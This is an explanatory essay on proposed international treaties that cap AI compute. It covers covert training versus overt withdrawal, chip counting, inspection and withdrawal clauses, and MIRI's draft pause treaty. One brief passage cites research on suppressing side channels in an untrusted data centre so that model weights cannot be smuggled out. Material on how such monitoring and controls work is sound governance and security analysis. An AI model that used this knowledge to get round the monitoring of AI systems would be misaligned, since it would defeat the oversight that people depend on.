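# Covert Training, Overt Withdrawal and the Timing of a Pause in AI Compute Treaties

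## What a compute treaty would limit and how it could fail

A compute treaty is a proposed agreement between states to restrain artificial intelligence by limiting the computing power, or compute, behind it. Most compute comes from specialised chips, which companies use to train AI models (adjusting a model's billions of internal numbers until it does its tasks well) and then to run them for customers. Supporters of a treaty want states to be able to slow or halt frontier training, which is the training of the most capable models. They fear that nobody could control such systems, or that one state could get them first and use them against the rest. A pause is an agreed halt or strict slowdown of frontier development. Chip production might or might not continue during a pause.

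A compute treaty can fail in two ways. A member can train in secret while claiming to comply, or it can openly stop complying. Much of the disagreement over what a treaty should contain comes from differing views on which is the greater danger.

### The politics in late 2026

No such treaty exists, though the idea gained support during 2026. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In it they ask the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. When the congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement a week later, it had more than 1,300 signatures, according to Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier"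 Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. The signatories went to a government because many in the industry expect to need a slowdown, but no company can slow down alone without losing ground to competitors, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). States face the same problem with one another, which is why there is interest in a treaty as well as in national laws.

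Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI twice in the autumn, but none of their reported commitments limits the compute that either country may use for training or opens a data centre to foreign inspectors. Their Washington summit of 25 September produced a plan for a channel to handle AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), but no binding agreement on AI (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). The White House said they had also agreed to speak of "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without going into what it means, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails"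 for AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

### Why chips are the thing to count

A government that wanted to limit AI could try to restrict ideas, data or chips. Ideas and data are easy to copy, and a trained model fits on a few hard drives. Chips are physical objects, and frontier training needs a great many of them.

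Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that the chips carry out. In mid-2026 the largest run with a known size was that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress. The Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can on paper perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Suppose it manages 40% of that in practice. The run then takes

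5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds,

or about 14.5 million chip-days. That is 145,000 H100s working for 100 days. A company with 1,000 of them would need forty years.

The H100 sold for about $34,000 at its release, so 145,000 of them would have cost nearly $5 billion. They would draw a few hundred megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Newer chips do more work each, but the compute used in frontier runs has grown faster than chip performance. According to Epoch AI, that compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance of a single chip has grown about 1.6 times a year. Frontier projects now need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 overview, *What you need to know about AI chips*.

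Few companies can make leading-edge AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates nearly all of them, including the ones that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory they need, which was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features. If these companies cooperated, inspectors could count most new chips as they left the factory, which is far easier than finding them afterwards.

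The exception is Huawei, the Chinese firm whose Ascend chips come from a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC. Counting those chips would require China's consent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

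Once sold, chips tend to end up in large data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a collection of research based on satellite images and building permits, covers 86 sites that together held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. Outsiders found this much from public evidence, which is encouraging for would-be inspectors. It is unclear how much of the other 56% is in large sites the researchers haven't yet reached and how much is in small ones, which are the greater concern for a treaty. A single site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s by mid-2026, enough by the arithmetic above to repeat the Grok 4 run in three weeks.

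Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But the owners of chips are often not their users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use from cloud companies, and that a company with headquarters in one country may build its data centres in another. Inspectors could use sales records to see who bought a chip, but they would still have to find out where it is and what it is being used for.

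### How much compute there is

A treaty that capped chips would need a common measure of computing power, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's specified peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the quantity of chips. Google's TPUv7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit is rough, because performance in use can differ from the specification, but it is simple to calculate.

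Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of those were running, assuming a three-month lag between sale and operation. Epoch AI found that the stock had tripled within the year. For 2026 there are good figures on growth but no comparable total. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

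If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, sales that year came to about 13 million. Growth of 2.5 times would bring 2026 sales to about 33 million and the total stock to a little above 50 million by the end of December. That total could easily be off by ten million or more, since Epoch AI's estimates of past sales are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. On any plausible estimate, more than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026 will be less than a year old. A treaty that took effect in January 2026 would have had well under half as much compute to govern as one that takes effect in January 2027.

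Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself, according to the customs and production data behind Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Customs records are poor evidence on smuggled chips, so the Chinese share is less certain than the American one. If both shares held for the stock at the end of 2025, the United States would have had about 14 million H100e and China about 2 million.

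China's tenth, two million H100e, is almost fourteen times the compute needed to complete the Grok 4 training run in 100 days. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, a company with one million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs the size of that for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at once. A treaty between the two countries would therefore have to bind both, even though their holdings are so unequal.

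### Covert training and overt withdrawal

The treaty's central rule would be a training threshold, an amount of computation in FLOP above which a training run is forbidden or requires a licence. Several governments already impose legal requirements on models above some threshold, but these usually involve paperwork, while a treaty might ban the training run itself. Researchers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same computation, so a fixed threshold that is safe one year may be too high a few years later.

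To apply the threshold, inspectors need to know where the chips are. A declared site is a data centre that a member has reported to the inspectors and opened to their monitoring. Verification means checking whether members comply. Inspectors count chips, check that declared sites run only what the treaty permits, and look for undeclared sites. Enforcement is the response when members do not comply, and it could range from a formal complaint through trade sanctions to an attack on a data centre.

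Covert training is forbidden training by a member that still claims to comply. Suppose a state declares all its large data centres and lets inspectors into each of them, but also buys 60,000 H100s through shell companies and installs them in a disused aluminium smelter, where heavy power lines would not look unusual. At the rate in the earlier calculation, these chips could complete a run of Grok 4's size in about eight months. They are a hidden stock, meaning chips that a member holds and the inspectors do not know about. A state could also cheat without a hidden stock, by disguising a forbidden run at a declared site as ordinary work for customers.

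In an overt withdrawal, a member openly stops complying with the treaty. Suppose a second state has 3 million H100e, all at declared sites and doing permitted work. Its government announces that the treaty no longer serves its security and sends the inspectors home. It then puts a million H100e on a run of the same size, which takes about two weeks if its engineers can get that many chips to work together efficiently. Inspectors have nothing to detect, and if the state has given whatever notice the treaty requires, it may not have broken the law.

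A defector's breakout time is how long it needs to get from what the treaty permits to a dangerous capability. The smelter's owner would need eight months, but nobody would use that time to stop it if the secret held. The state that withdraws would need only two weeks, though the other members would learn of the withdrawal on the first day and have those two weeks to respond.

Whether negotiators should worry more about covert training or overt withdrawal depends heavily on how much computation a dangerous model takes. Companies have already trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP without catastrophe. If the danger began at twenty times that amount, 10^28 FLOP, the smelter would need over thirteen years, and few secrets of that size last that long. The state that withdrew could do it in a little over three months with all 3 million of its H100e. Better training methods would make covert training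 a greater concern, since they bring dangerous models within reach of smaller hidden stocks. Rival proposals to cap chips early, to keep building them under joint monitoring, or to freeze hardware while software advances slowly are based partly on different guesses about these quantities. Even good verification leaves the risk of withdrawal, because a state can still use a chip that inspectors moved from a smelter to a declared site on the day it leaves the treaty.

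## How inspectors can tell covert training from overt withdrawal

The smelter and the state that sends its inspectors home are deliberately clear-cut examples. In practice, a member might switch off a camera and blame a power cut, or turn inspectors away from one building while letting them into forty others. The other members would have to judge whether this was an accident, a secret training run or the first step of a withdrawal, and they might have to act before they were sure.

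Inspectors have to distinguish four cases: training on hidden chips, forbidden training at a declared site, overt withdrawal, and secret preparation followed by an open exit. When they suspect covert training, they have to find out whether it is happening. Everyone already knows about an overt withdrawal, so what matters then is how much time is left and who will act.

Much of the technical work on verification is about catching cheats. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for example, lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research. It groups them by target: covert projects, high-risk organisations that members have declared, declared chips, and non-proliferation in general. None of these targets is a member that openly leaves.

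*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that covers both covert training and overt withdrawal. The paper was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to stop the race to build AI far smarter than humans. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting covert violations would not prevent overt ones, so they rely on enforcement for those.

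### What inspectors would see

Inspectors could not observe a hidden site directly, so they would have to rely on traces, such as inconsistent sales records, a cooling plant too large for its building, or a disclosure by an employee. These traces might take months to appear, if they appeared at all. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that searchers could find most sites of 10,000 H100e or more if nobody were concealing them, but could not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

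At the rate used earlier, the smelter's 60,000 H100s would pass the training threshold of 10^24 FLOP in under twelve hours. Inspectors are unlikely to catch so short a run in progress, so it makes more sense to forbid the undeclared chips. The draft therefore prohibits keeping any cluster of more than 16 H100e outside a declared site. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because that many H100s would need about two years to reach the training threshold. Once inspectors find a larger undeclared cluster, they do not have to prove what it was computing. Before that, they face the hard decision of whether to demand access to a particular building when they have only traces to go on.

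To catch a member cheating at a declared site, inspectors would have cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and the operator's account of the work, parts of which they could rerun to see whether the results match. A forbidden run would show up as a mismatch between the declared work and the measurements. Amazon's site in Indiana could pass 10^24 FLOP in an hour, so monthly visits would be too infrequent, and the draft calls for continuous verification. When inspectors find a mismatch, they have to decide whether it is a mistake or a lie. While they decide, the operator must power off any chips whose use they cannot verify, and inspectors keep checking that those chips stay off.

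A declared site can also contain a hidden one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies the design of the nuclear plants it monitors. A similar check on data centres could reveal a walled-off room full of chips.

The need for secrecy limits a state that trains covertly in ways that don't apply to one that has withdrawn openly. Defenders can keep adding layers of detection against an opponent who must stay hidden, according to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, and they can tolerate small leaks. At 5 kilobits a second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years.

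Inspectors would learn of an overt withdrawal within hours, from a diplomatic letter or a locked gate. They would then need to tell the other governments how many chips the departing state has, where they are and what they were last running, because those facts largely determine the breakout time. The governments would have to decide whether they could respond within that time.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses the term "response window" for the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance, but the idea applies equally to an open one. In Gan's illustrative model, compute doubles every six months during a pause. A country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader if it broke out at the start, and less than six months if it broke out two years later. The same warning therefore leaves less time to respond as chips accumulate. Forethought's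 *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if a deal collapsed, the compute built up under it would speed up an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems that do AI research.

The worst case for the other members may be a state that prepares secretly and then withdraws openly. Before withdrawing, it might have trained nothing forbidden but designed the run, tested the code on small models, built empty halls with power connections and worked out how to disable the monitoring equipment. These preparations would leave inspectors even fewer traces than a hidden cluster would, and some might be legal. The withdrawal itself would look ordinary to inspectors. If they calculated the breakout time from the declared chips and assumed the state had not prepared, they would overestimate it.

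*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a version of this for chips with built-in restrictions. If one side has secretly learned to circumvent the restrictions, the other side may need longer to free its own chips after it finds out, and the defector's lead grows. So when a member announces its withdrawal, the others have to decide whether they know everything it has. A sensible first step would be to reopen every unresolved alarm about that member.

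### How treaty duties turn suspicion into a breach

Most early signs have innocent explanations. Chips may be missing because they failed and operators threw them away. A military base may refuse foreign visitors for reasons unrelated to AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that surveillance that detects digging may not distinguish a data centre from other underground construction. A steady load of 10 megawatts could come from 10,000 H100s or from a paper mill.

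A treaty can deal with much of this problem by giving members duties that are easy to check, such as admitting inspectors to a site by a set time. It is much easier to establish whether a state met that deadline than whether it trained a forbidden model.

Missing chips are a good example. Under the draft, each member has 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Except in emergencies, it must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval. Broken chips count as working ones until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. If inspectors find 5,000 chips gone from a hall and the member never gave notice, it has broken the treaty wherever the chips went. It cannot excuse itself by saying that the chips failed and a contractor scrapped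 them.

The power-off rule is the main safeguard when a sensor breaks. It prevents a dishonest operator from exploiting the blind spot, though an honest one also loses some computing time. Negotiators could add a repair deadline, after which a broken sensor would no longer be an acceptable excuse.

Any member may also ask another to explain itself. The draft allows 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it, half of what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the member that asked can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the order. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Nobody could remove the smelter's roughly 7,500 eight-chip servers under those conditions. But a hundred H100s fit in one 12-metre container,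 and a lorry could take them away before the watch began.

The inspection clause is weakest against the United States and China, which hold most of the world's compute. Under the draft, an Executive Council orders inspections by consensus, and those two countries are its first members. Either could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory without breaking any rule, whereas Brazil would be in breach if it turned inspectors away after an order.

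Scher and colleagues modelled the clause on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it. The equivalent for a council of two would be to go ahead unless both object. The draft partly compensates by providing for the United States and China to run their own intelligence efforts. It also forbids members from deliberately concealing things from satellites and other remote sensing, so camouflage over a cooling plant would be a breach regardless of what was underneath.

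The withdrawal clause lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it has to hand over its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently inoperable, under supervision. A state that followed these rules would have very little left to train on. If it kept its chips instead, it would be in clear breach from the day it shut out the inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that the requirement to give up or disable hardware goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

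The clause cannot make a state wait out the notice period. A government that needs two weeks for its training run will not spend a year dismantling its data centres first. The notice period is useful mainly because it prevents disputes over whether the state has breached the treaty.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal because he is concerned with a different danger. A country outside the treaty might acquire enough chips to draw level with the leading members, and the members would need to be free of the treaty in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Four months' notice would be fairly short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. The choice of notice period depends on whether the clause should protect the members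 that stay, who benefit from long notice, or a member with a good reason to leave, who benefits from short notice.

Negotiators could also leave the withdrawal clause out. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members generally have no right to leave a treaty without such a clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Almost every exit would then be a breach. But a state that sees no lawful way out is less likely to join and, in Finke's view, more likely to cheat if it joins.

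### How much one alarm is worth

Some procedural breaches will be innocent, because a large country will have thousands of clusters above 16 H100e and honest operators will lose track of some of them. Inspectors therefore still have to estimate how likely a breach, or any other alarm, is to indicate a covert project.

Here is an invented example. Suppose the chance that a given member has a covert project is 2%. A detection method raises an alarm in 80% of the cases where there is a project, and in 10% of the cases where there is none. Out of 1,000 such members, 20 would have a project, and the method would flag 16 of them. It would also flag 98 of the 980 innocent ones. The chance that a flagged member has a project is

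16 ÷ (16 + 98) ≈ 14%.

A second method with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, would flag about 13 of the 16 guilty members and 10 of the 98 innocent ones. Two alarms therefore raise the chance of guilt to about 57%. If the second method raises no alarm, the chance falls to 3.5%. At 57%, a government could reasonably demand an inspection, but bombing a data centre would be reckless. A third independent alarm would bring the chance to 91%.

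A treaty should not require three kinds of evidence to all agree, because each extra condition also lets more guilty members through.

| Evidence required before acting | Projects caught, out of 20 | Innocent members flagged, out of 980 | Chance that a flagged member has a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method, one alarm | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Two methods, both alarms | 13 | 10 | 57% |
| Three methods, all three alarms | 10 | 1 | 91% |
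| Three methods, at least two alarms | 18 | 27 | 40% |
| Five methods, at least three alarms | 19 | 8 | 69% |

If three methods must all agree, half of the projects escape detection. If any three of five methods are enough, inspectors catch nearly all of the projects and accuse fewer innocent members than they would with two methods that must both agree. On these numbers, a treaty should have about five kinds of evidence and let members act when any three agree.

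This works only if the methods are independent. Infrared images and electricity records would both flag a cryptocurrency mine, because it is hot and uses a lot of power. If two methods always make the same mistakes, the second alarm adds no information and the chance stays at 14%. Sales records and the testimony of former employees are better checks on a power reading, since a cryptocurrency mine would not usually cause the same error in them.

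Harack, Trager and colleagues also conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that verifiers will often need combinations of tools, because every tool is imperfect. They distinguish unilateral techniques, such as satellite imagery and spying, from cooperative ones that need the help of the state under inspection. A treaty also needs both kinds because a departing member can end all the cooperative techniques within hours, and the other members would then have to follow its progress with whatever still works from outside.

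The starting estimate matters too. A government that initially saw a 10% chance of a project would raise its estimate to 47% after one alarm and 88% after two. Washington and Beijing could look at the same evidence about each other and disagree in good faith over whether it justified a response.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites, where they might also spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides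 had other disagreements, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

The dispute was about covert violations throughout. The negotiators banned only what they could check without entering each other's territory. An AI treaty could similarly limit the large data centres that satellites can see and leave small clusters unrestricted. In 1974 the two countries agreed to stop underground tests above 150 kilotons. Large explosions are easier to detect than small ones, just as large data centres are easier to find. A training threshold would have the same advantage only while dangerous training needs a lot of chips.

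The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, rather than three or seven, but false alarms could use up most of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite government figures that identify 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone. At a false alarm rate of 10%, inspecting the wrongly flagged sites would use up 14 of the 20. Inspectors should save challenge inspections for sites that two or three other methods have already flagged. A visit is much more accurate than the methods in the invented example, because inspectors inside a data centre can see what it is.

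More inspections would also expose more secrets. Daley draws on an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that the access that lets a state judge compliance can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. He expects AI to worsen this problem, since better analysis lets a rival learn more about cheating and about everything else from the same data.

### North Korea's two exits

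North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, began as a covert case. The IAEA received intelligence about undeclared plutonium production and demanded a special inspection, which North Korea refused. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, giving the three months' notice the treaty requires. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002. The following month it announced its withdrawal again and argued that it had only one day of notice left.

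The inspection system worked fairly well. Inspectors could not say exactly how much plutonium North Korea had made, but its refusal to admit them turned a dispute over measurements into an open breach almost ten years before it finally left the treaty. The notice clause worked badly because the treaty has no rule on whether a state can suspend the notice period and resume it a decade later, and North Korea used this gap to leave almost overnight. Negotiators of a compute treaty could close the gap with one sentence requiring a member that suspends its withdrawal to begin the full notice period again.

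It is less clear that a better clause would have changed the outcome. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, even though North Korea considered itself outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues treat this as a precedent for acting against a former member, but they admit that the sanctions did not end the weapons programme.

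Other governments had nearly four years to respond between North Korea's second announcement that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its first nuclear test. They would have only weeks or months if a state sent AI treaty inspectors home and kept its chips running.

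## The case for stopping early and capping chips

One way to avoid having only weeks to respond is to stop AI development while dangerous systems are still a long way off. MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty, wants a coalition led by the United States and China to halt large training runs and research that makes training more efficient. The halt would last until AI could advance safely, which might take decades. The team compared four broad ways of governing AI and concluded that only a halt avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) repeats this conclusion.

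### Why stop before the danger is visible

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver can't see the edge but knows the car is getting closer to it, so it makes sense to brake.

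This argument only persuades people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. MIRI expects a superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, because developers cannot reliably make an AI pursue the goals they intend (the alignment problem). Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything.

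Waiting for clearer signs of danger would make a treaty harder to enforce, even if governments accept all this. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones. Chips would also have spread further by then. And governments that saw a treaty coming would have time to build large secret sites, which Scher and colleagues thought probably did not exist in 2025.

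A halt by one country would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else carry on, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### How low to set the thresholds

Ideally a treaty would limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can measure that until after training, when it may be too late. Developers can estimate how much computation a training run will use before it starts, so the draft limits computation instead.

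| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with advance approval, under monitoring, using approved methods only |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model from before the treaty | Forbidden |

Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed that threshold by accident. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. That is a 500th of the computation used to train Grok 4, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. Many of those models are freely available and nobody could recall them. People could keep using them, but the limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would rule out large modifications.

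MIRI did not consider the leading models of 2025 dangerous in the relevant sense. It set the limit below them because they seemed close to some dangerous capabilities, and because researchers keep getting more out of the same computation. A common estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that it might fall by a factor of 60 for developers catching up with what others have already achieved. If so, the limit is much less cautious than it looks, because a developer who stayed just under it in late 2026 could match a model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year earlier.

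MIRI acknowledges that its thresholds are a gamble. They are safe only if 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods known when the treaty begins, and 10^22 FLOP is too little even with methods that someone discovers illegally afterwards. If either assumption began to look wrong, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the thresholds for 30 days. Keeping the change after that would require the agreement of both the United States and China.

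For a run between the two limits, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. If 10^24 FLOP costs a million dollars, 10^22 costs roughly $10,000, so a Chinese inspector could block a small project at a university in Ohio. The draft allows exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and negotiators would probably have to make them generous.

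### Finding chips and controlling new ones

To enforce the thresholds, inspectors would have to bring nearly all AI chips into declared sites. They would start with the largest clusters, which could be used to break the limits fastest and are the easiest to find. On the first day, officials would visit every site with more than 10,000 H100e, partly to stop anyone from taking chips away. They would reach sites above 1,000 by day 10 and sites above 100 by day 100. Most chips are in large clusters, so most of the world's compute would be monitored early.

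National authorities would use sales records, interviews with data centre technicians and sting operations against smugglers to look for the smaller clusters. They could also pay owners to come forward. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, but anyone with fewer than 1,000 H100e would have to move them to a larger monitored site.

Scher and colleagues expect the search for clusters between 16 and 100 H100e to take up to two years. But the register of clusters is due within 120 days, so many honest members would be in breach from the start. Negotiators should set a deadline that members can realistically meet, because many meaningless breaches would make serious ones harder to notice.

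The threshold of 16 H100e is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Scher described an earlier draft with a threshold of 8, which would have left less compute unmonitored but required inspectors to find even smaller clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the team has since added a memory limit to make it harder to spread a training run over many small sites.

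Inspectors would track new chips from the factories that make their processors and memory to their installation in a declared site. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could buy chips from one another fairly easily, but any transfer of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues are stricter about the machines because an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a state with chips long after that state left the treaty.

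The treaty allows the Executive Council to cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year but does not require it to. The cap would allow for replacements and modest growth but not stockpiling, so a member that withdrew would need longer to build a superintelligence. The United States and China could each block the cap, so it might never come into force. Negotiators worried about withdrawal would want to write a specific cap into the treaty itself.

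Inspectors would also have to check what the chips at declared sites were doing. Scher describes one method, in which inspectors would allow each group of chips only a slow connection to the rest. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its internal numbers, while groups of chips that answer users' questions barely need to communicate with other groups. With slow connections, the chips could still run existing models, but a large training run would be very inefficient. The method would fail if developers learned to train well over slow connections, which is one reason the draft restricts research as well as chips.

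### Why the plan also bans research

If researchers kept finding ways to train better models with fewer chips, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to keep falling. At the threefold rate, it would have to fall from 16 H100e to about 5 after one year and less than 1 after three to give the same protection. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

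Taking away researchers' chips would not be enough to stop them from developing new AI methods. MIRI cites early evidence that about two-thirds of recent innovations took less computing power than 16 H100s to develop and test, so a cap at that level would not have affected them.

The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on ways to train outside monitored sites. It also restricts work on manufacturing AI chips and on designing more efficient ones, which use less power for the same performance and are easier to hide. The technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

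Inspectors would check compliance by keeping track of people who work on AI. Leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and MIRI's rough guess is that progress in algorithms would fall to a third of its current speed if the top 500 researchers stopped work. Inspectors could interview these people, monitor where they work and place auditors in companies that used to do frontier research. The United States already keeps two resident inspectors at each of its nuclear power plants.

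The research ban is the least developed part of the plan. In November 2025, MIRI had not precisely defined the research it wanted to ban or settled on a way to verify the ban. It has since published the 28 verification methods described above, which fill part of the gap. A ban might also conflict with free speech protections in the United States. American law treats some nuclear weapons research as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, but Scher notes that the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

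The plan also assumes that people do most AI research. If AI systems did it instead, inspectors would learn little from monitoring 500 people. They would have to find out what problems the models in each large data centre were working on, which is much harder. MIRI gives this as one of the main reasons to act early. The assumption was safer in 2025 than it is now, since AI systems do a growing share of the research at leading companies.

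### From sanctions to air strikes

Enforcement would begin with the questions and inspections described earlier. If the United States and China agreed that a member had broken the rules, they could impose extra monitoring, make it give up hardware or call for sanctions. The next step would be what the draft calls protective actions, which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

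A member could take protective action without the council's permission if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build a superintelligence, or was about to. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits has this aim. An unauthorised run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a 250th the size of Grok 4's, could therefore provide legal grounds for an air strike, although the strike would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

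An attacker would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext to overthrow a government, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

Under the treaty, the United States could not inspect a suspected site in China if China objected, but it could claim a right to bomb it. Negotiators should make inspections harder to veto so that governments can try them before using force. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran could not respond with nuclear weapons, as China or the United States could.

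### Why MIRI worries most about hidden projects

MIRI expects a treaty like this only if the American and Chinese leaders come to share much of its fear of superintelligence. These leaders would have little reason to withdraw and race, because they would expect to die with everyone else if they won. They would also be willing to attack anyone who tried. A government that could not show it was complying should expect the others to destroy its AI infrastructure, which MIRI calls "verification at gunpoint".

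Governments can only attack projects they know about, so the most obvious way around this deterrent is to hide the project. Scher and colleagues give countries outside the agreement and covert state projects inside it as examples of who might defeat it, but they don't mention a leading member that openly withdraws.

The low thresholds also make small hidden stocks more important. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the world's total. MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape the search. At the chip speed MIRI assumes for its thresholds, 500,000 H100e would be enough to repeat the Grok 4 run in about 12 days. At the slower speed assumed earlier for the smelter, it would take about a month. The number of hidden chips should fall as they wear out.

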